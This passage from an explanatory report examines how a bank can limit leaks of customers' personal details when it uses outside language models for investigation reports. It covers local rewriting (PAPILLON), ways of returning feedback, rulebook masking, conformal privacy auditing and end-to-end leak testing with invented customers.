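A bank can also avoid sending the note to an outside model. *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a local model reads the full request and writes a new question without the private details. An outside model answers that question, and the local model combines the answer with the original request. For the Marsh report, the local model might ask how to describe several payments by a club officer whose authority is unclear. The local model would then write the paragraph with the real name and amounts, so the bank would need no mapping table.

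The researchers tested this on 237 real user requests to ChatGPT. They asked a language model whether each answer was at least as good as the original, and counted the private details that reached the outside model.

| System | Answers at least as good | Private details sent out |
|---|---|---|
| Outside model (GPT-4o mini), full request | 88.2% | 100% |
| Outside model, masked request | 77.2% | 0% |
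| PAPILLON | 85.5% | 7.5% |
| Local model alone (Llama 3.1 8B) | 81.5% | 0% |

PAPILLON did better than plain masking, but so did the local model by itself. Adding the outside model gained only four percentage points and leaked some personal details. An outside model may be more worthwhile when it is much stronger than the local one. The quality judgements, which a language model made, are also rough, as human raters agreed with them only 65 to 71 per cent of the time.

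Sometimes the new question didn't match the user's request. In one case, the user wanted help rewriting an email, but the local model asked about cheap ways to travel. The tests also covered only single requests. Over a long investigation, a series of vague questions could still collectively describe Elena Marsh.

### Three ways to return feedback

All of these methods work on text before a model reads it. The investigator edits the report later and can add new names, such as Owen Pryce's. The bank could send the feedback vendor something other than the edited report instead of masking that report again.

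| What the bank sends | In the Marsh case | What the vendor can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| The original masked draft | "[PERSON_1], treasurer of a rowing club, made five transfers" | What the investigator changed |
| A coded rating | "Purpose of payments: missing. Importance: 2 of 3" | What a better sentence would look like |
| Totals from an evaluation inside the bank | "Purpose missing in 212 of 1,000 drafts" | Which drafts went wrong, and why |

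If the bank returns the original masked draft, Thornmere, the boathouse and the builder stay inside the bank. A model provider that also collects the feedback receives nothing new, because its own model wrote the draft. A separate vendor would still see "treasurer of a rowing club" and any name that the first round of masking missed. The bank has to save this draft before restoring the names, because masking a restored copy would reintroduce the risks of re-masking.

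The vendor would lose the correction, which is the most useful part of the feedback. The draft describes the purpose of the transfers as unclear and does not show that the investigator later learned about a boathouse.

A coded rating can convey some of this without free text. A form with eight tick-boxes and a five-point score allows 2^8 × 5 = 1,280 answers, far too few to give each of Britain's 69 million people a different one. But forms must not share a case number, or the vendor could link the ratings. The form also needs a code for "the investigator added new information". Otherwise the vendor would blame the model for leaving out details, such as a boathouse, that were not in the original note.

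Forms only record problems that someone anticipated. If a draft subtly implies that Elena Marsh is guilty, the form may have no box for that. Staff will then ask for an "other comments" field, and names will start to leak again through it.

Evaluation inside the bank loses the least information, because a colleague or a local model can compare the draft with the final report, including the real names. However, it takes staff time, and the bank gives up the vendor's expertise and any comparison with other banks. More employees may also read about Marsh's money, so the limits on who can unmask a report matter more.

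Even totals can reveal an individual result. If the bank reports total results for 1,000 drafts and then for the same 1,000 plus hers, the difference between the totals is her result. The bank should report only on large batches that don't overlap in this way, or add noise to each total once and reuse the noisy total, as RootGuard does with other figures.

For most purposes, the bank could send the original masked draft with a coded rating and keep the corrections to itself. If the vendor needs to see what a good correction looks like, an investigator can invent a case with the same fault and correct it.

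### When the answer depends on a name

Some questions make no sense once the software masks their subject. Grötzner and Tippe argue in *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder* (2026) that strong privacy and high usefulness can exclude each other in technical work. Their title refers to a test the ICO recommends for whether a competent and determined person with access to the internet and public records could identify someone.

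In one study, a language model received a rulebook based on the GDPR and German law on trade secrets. The model removed details that the request didn't need, replaced names with fictional ones and made other details vaguer. If it estimated that fewer than five people or organisations would still fit the description, it deleted the detail. On 127 test prompts, this hid 90 per cent of the trade secrets that were recognisable only from context, compared with 3 per cent for Presidio.

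Human judges then compared the answers to the original prompts with the answers to the masked ones. A severe loss meant that the masking had destroyed the point of the request, and a moderate loss meant a less precise answer.

| Test prompts | Rulebook: severe loss | Rulebook: moderate loss | Presidio: severe loss | Presidio: moderate loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 ordinary prompts | 16.0% | 1.3% | 17.3% | 2.7% |
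| 25 invented prompts full of private details | 28.0% | 36.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% |
| 27 long or difficult prompts | 14.8% | 33.3% | 40.7% | 29.6% |

The evidence for the claim about technical work is the middle row and one worked example. In the example, a user can't activate a program called PhotoMaster Pro X and quotes an error code. The masking software changes the program's name but leaves the code, which can't be interpreted without the name, so the outside model gives generic advice.

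This is weak evidence that privacy and usefulness exclude each other. The example treats PhotoMaster as a commercial product, so its name alone would hardly identify a customer. The software could have kept the name and hidden only the licence key. Grötzner and Tippe attribute the failure to the model's priorities. Privacy and usefulness would conflict if, for example, the error were in a program that only one company uses. In the middle row, 28 per cent is 7 of 25 prompts and Presidio's 16 per cent is 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

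Placeholders work unless the model needs outside knowledge about the particular thing they hide. For example, a model can average [PERSON_1]'s transfers without her name, but it can't determine whether the rules of [ORGANISATION_1] let a treasurer pay a builder without a second signature. The bank would have to look up the club's rules itself and paraphrase the relevant one, because someone could identify the club by searching for an exact quotation.

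The privacy results are also limited because nobody tried to identify a real person, and the model estimated how many people would fit a description from memory, without searching the web. Grötzner and Tippe used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a stand-in for a local model because the small models they tried, with up to 12 billion parameters, couldn't apply the rulebook reliably. Duan and colleagues had more success with an 8-billion-parameter model by giving the arbitrator a narrower task. The abstract also reports a correlation of 0.985 between how long the model reasons and how well it masks, but in the results that figure relates the length of the reasoning to the time it took.

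### How many candidates remain

Since no safeguard removes all the risk, the bank has to measure what is left. An attack that identifies 5 people from 100 notes gives a success rate for those notes. Huang, Haffari and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Privacy Auditing*, offer a guarantee about the next one. Their method produces a set of candidates that a chosen attacker can't rule out. With 99 earlier notes and a confidence level of 95 per cent, it works like this:

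1. The bank takes 99 masked notes whose subjects it knows, and chooses an attacker and a list of candidates.
2. For each note, the attacker gives every candidate a probability. The bank adds up the probabilities of the right person and of everyone ranked at least as high. The sum is the note's score.
3. The bank sorts the 99 scores and takes the 95th smallest as its threshold.
4. For a new note, it calculates the same sum for each candidate and keeps those at or below the threshold.

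For n notes and an accepted error rate α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

Suppose the threshold is 0.90, and the attacker gives Elena Marsh a probability of 0.55 and three other treasurers 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. The running totals are 0.55, 0.80, 0.95 and 1.00, so the set contains Marsh and one other treasurer.

The guarantee follows from how the scores are ranked. If the new note comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined order. It therefore has at least a 95 per cent chance of being in the first 95, and whenever it is, the set includes the right person. This holds however good or bad the attacker is. But the 95 per cent figure is an average over all notes, so the method could miss the right person in every case like Marsh's if such cases are rare enough.

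The size of the set depends heavily on what information the attacker has. Huang and colleagues tested the method on European court rulings with 1,268 candidates.

| What the attacker has about each case | Typical size of the set | First guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the case | 1,268 | 5.2% |
| Keywords | 1 | 97.3% |
| The text of the case | 1 | 99.4% |

A bank that tested only the weakest attacker would conclude that nobody could narrow the list at all.

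A large set can also be falsely reassuring. When the quasi-identifiers in the rulings were masked as well, the typical set for the attacker with keywords grew to four, yet its first guess was still right 87 per cent of the time. In a test on descriptions of fictional people, the typical set contained about 170 candidates, but the first guess was right half the time. The threshold has to be high enough to cover the hardest texts, so the sets for easy texts include extra candidates. The guarantee only limits how often the right person is missing from the set. The attacker may still consider some candidates more likely than others, and a better attacker might be able to shrink the set. A bank should therefore report the accuracy of the first guess next to the size of the set.

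The candidate list matters as well. If the right person is missing from it with probability ρ, the guarantee falls to

(1 − ρ) × (1 − α)

With ρ at 16 per cent and α at 5 per cent, this is about 80 per cent. The guarantee also no longer holds when the attacker changes. In a test on blog authors, the researchers set the threshold for an attacker with ten known posts per author and then gave the attacker only one. The set contained the right author 83.5 per cent of the time instead of 95 per cent. The bank would have to recalculate the threshold for every new model, prompt or masking method.

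### Testing the whole workflow

A bank could pass all these tests on its masked notes and still leak names through a search or a comment box. To find such leaks, it can run invented customer records through the whole process.

The invented customers need to appear on web pages, or a search would find nothing and the masking would look safer than it is. Testers can build a closed collection of pages, including club committee lists, local news and professional profiles, and add similar people as decoys. Some customers, like Elena Marsh, should be easy to find, and others should barely appear. A few should be left out entirely, to measure how often an attacker identifies the wrong person.

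The testers also plant a different name at each stage, so that any name that gets out reveals where it escaped.

| Where the testers plant a name | What has failed if it leaves the bank |
|---|---|
| The original note | The first round of masking |
| The investigator's edit | Re-masking |
| A stored report on an earlier case | Masking of retrieved text |
| A comment on the draft | The feedback form's protection |

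Some of these names should be ordinary and others unusual, because detectors handle the two kinds differently. Real investigators should then edit, rate and discuss the drafts as they normally would. The bank must make sure that nobody sends the authorities a report on an invented customer.

Meanwhile, the testers collect all data that leaves the bank, including prompts, searches, tool calls, ratings, error reports and logs sent to monitoring companies. They should capture it at the edge of the bank's network, because an application's own log may omit transfers its developers forgot about. They can then search the captured data for the planted names to find leaks where the names appear unchanged.

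The remaining safeguards have to be tested with a simulated attack. The testers give a strong model everything that one recipient would hold, in the order it arrived, along with access to the closed web pages. They do this separately for the model provider, the feedback vendor and a thief with the logs. If one company plays two roles, they combine what it would hold in each. The attacking model should be told how the masking works and given several attempts at each case. Repeating the attack with only the first masked message shows how much the rest of the history helps the attacker.

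The testers should report how many people were named correctly and how many wrongly, rather than the share of details masked. By the formula above, identifying nobody in 60 cases is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 5 per cent. Bringing that upper limit below 1 per cent takes about 300 cases with nobody identified. The testers should also check that the finished reports are accurate, since software that deleted everything would pass the privacy test.

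Invented profiles may be tidier than those of real people, so the bank could also test with a few staff who agree to let the attacker search for them on the real web.

The bank should repeat the full test whenever it changes a model, a vendor or a form. When a stronger model is released elsewhere, the bank can use it to attack the copies it has already collected. If the new model identifies people whom the old one couldn't, the real notes the bank sent out in the same period are probably exposed too, and the bank may have to ask the companies that hold them to delete them.
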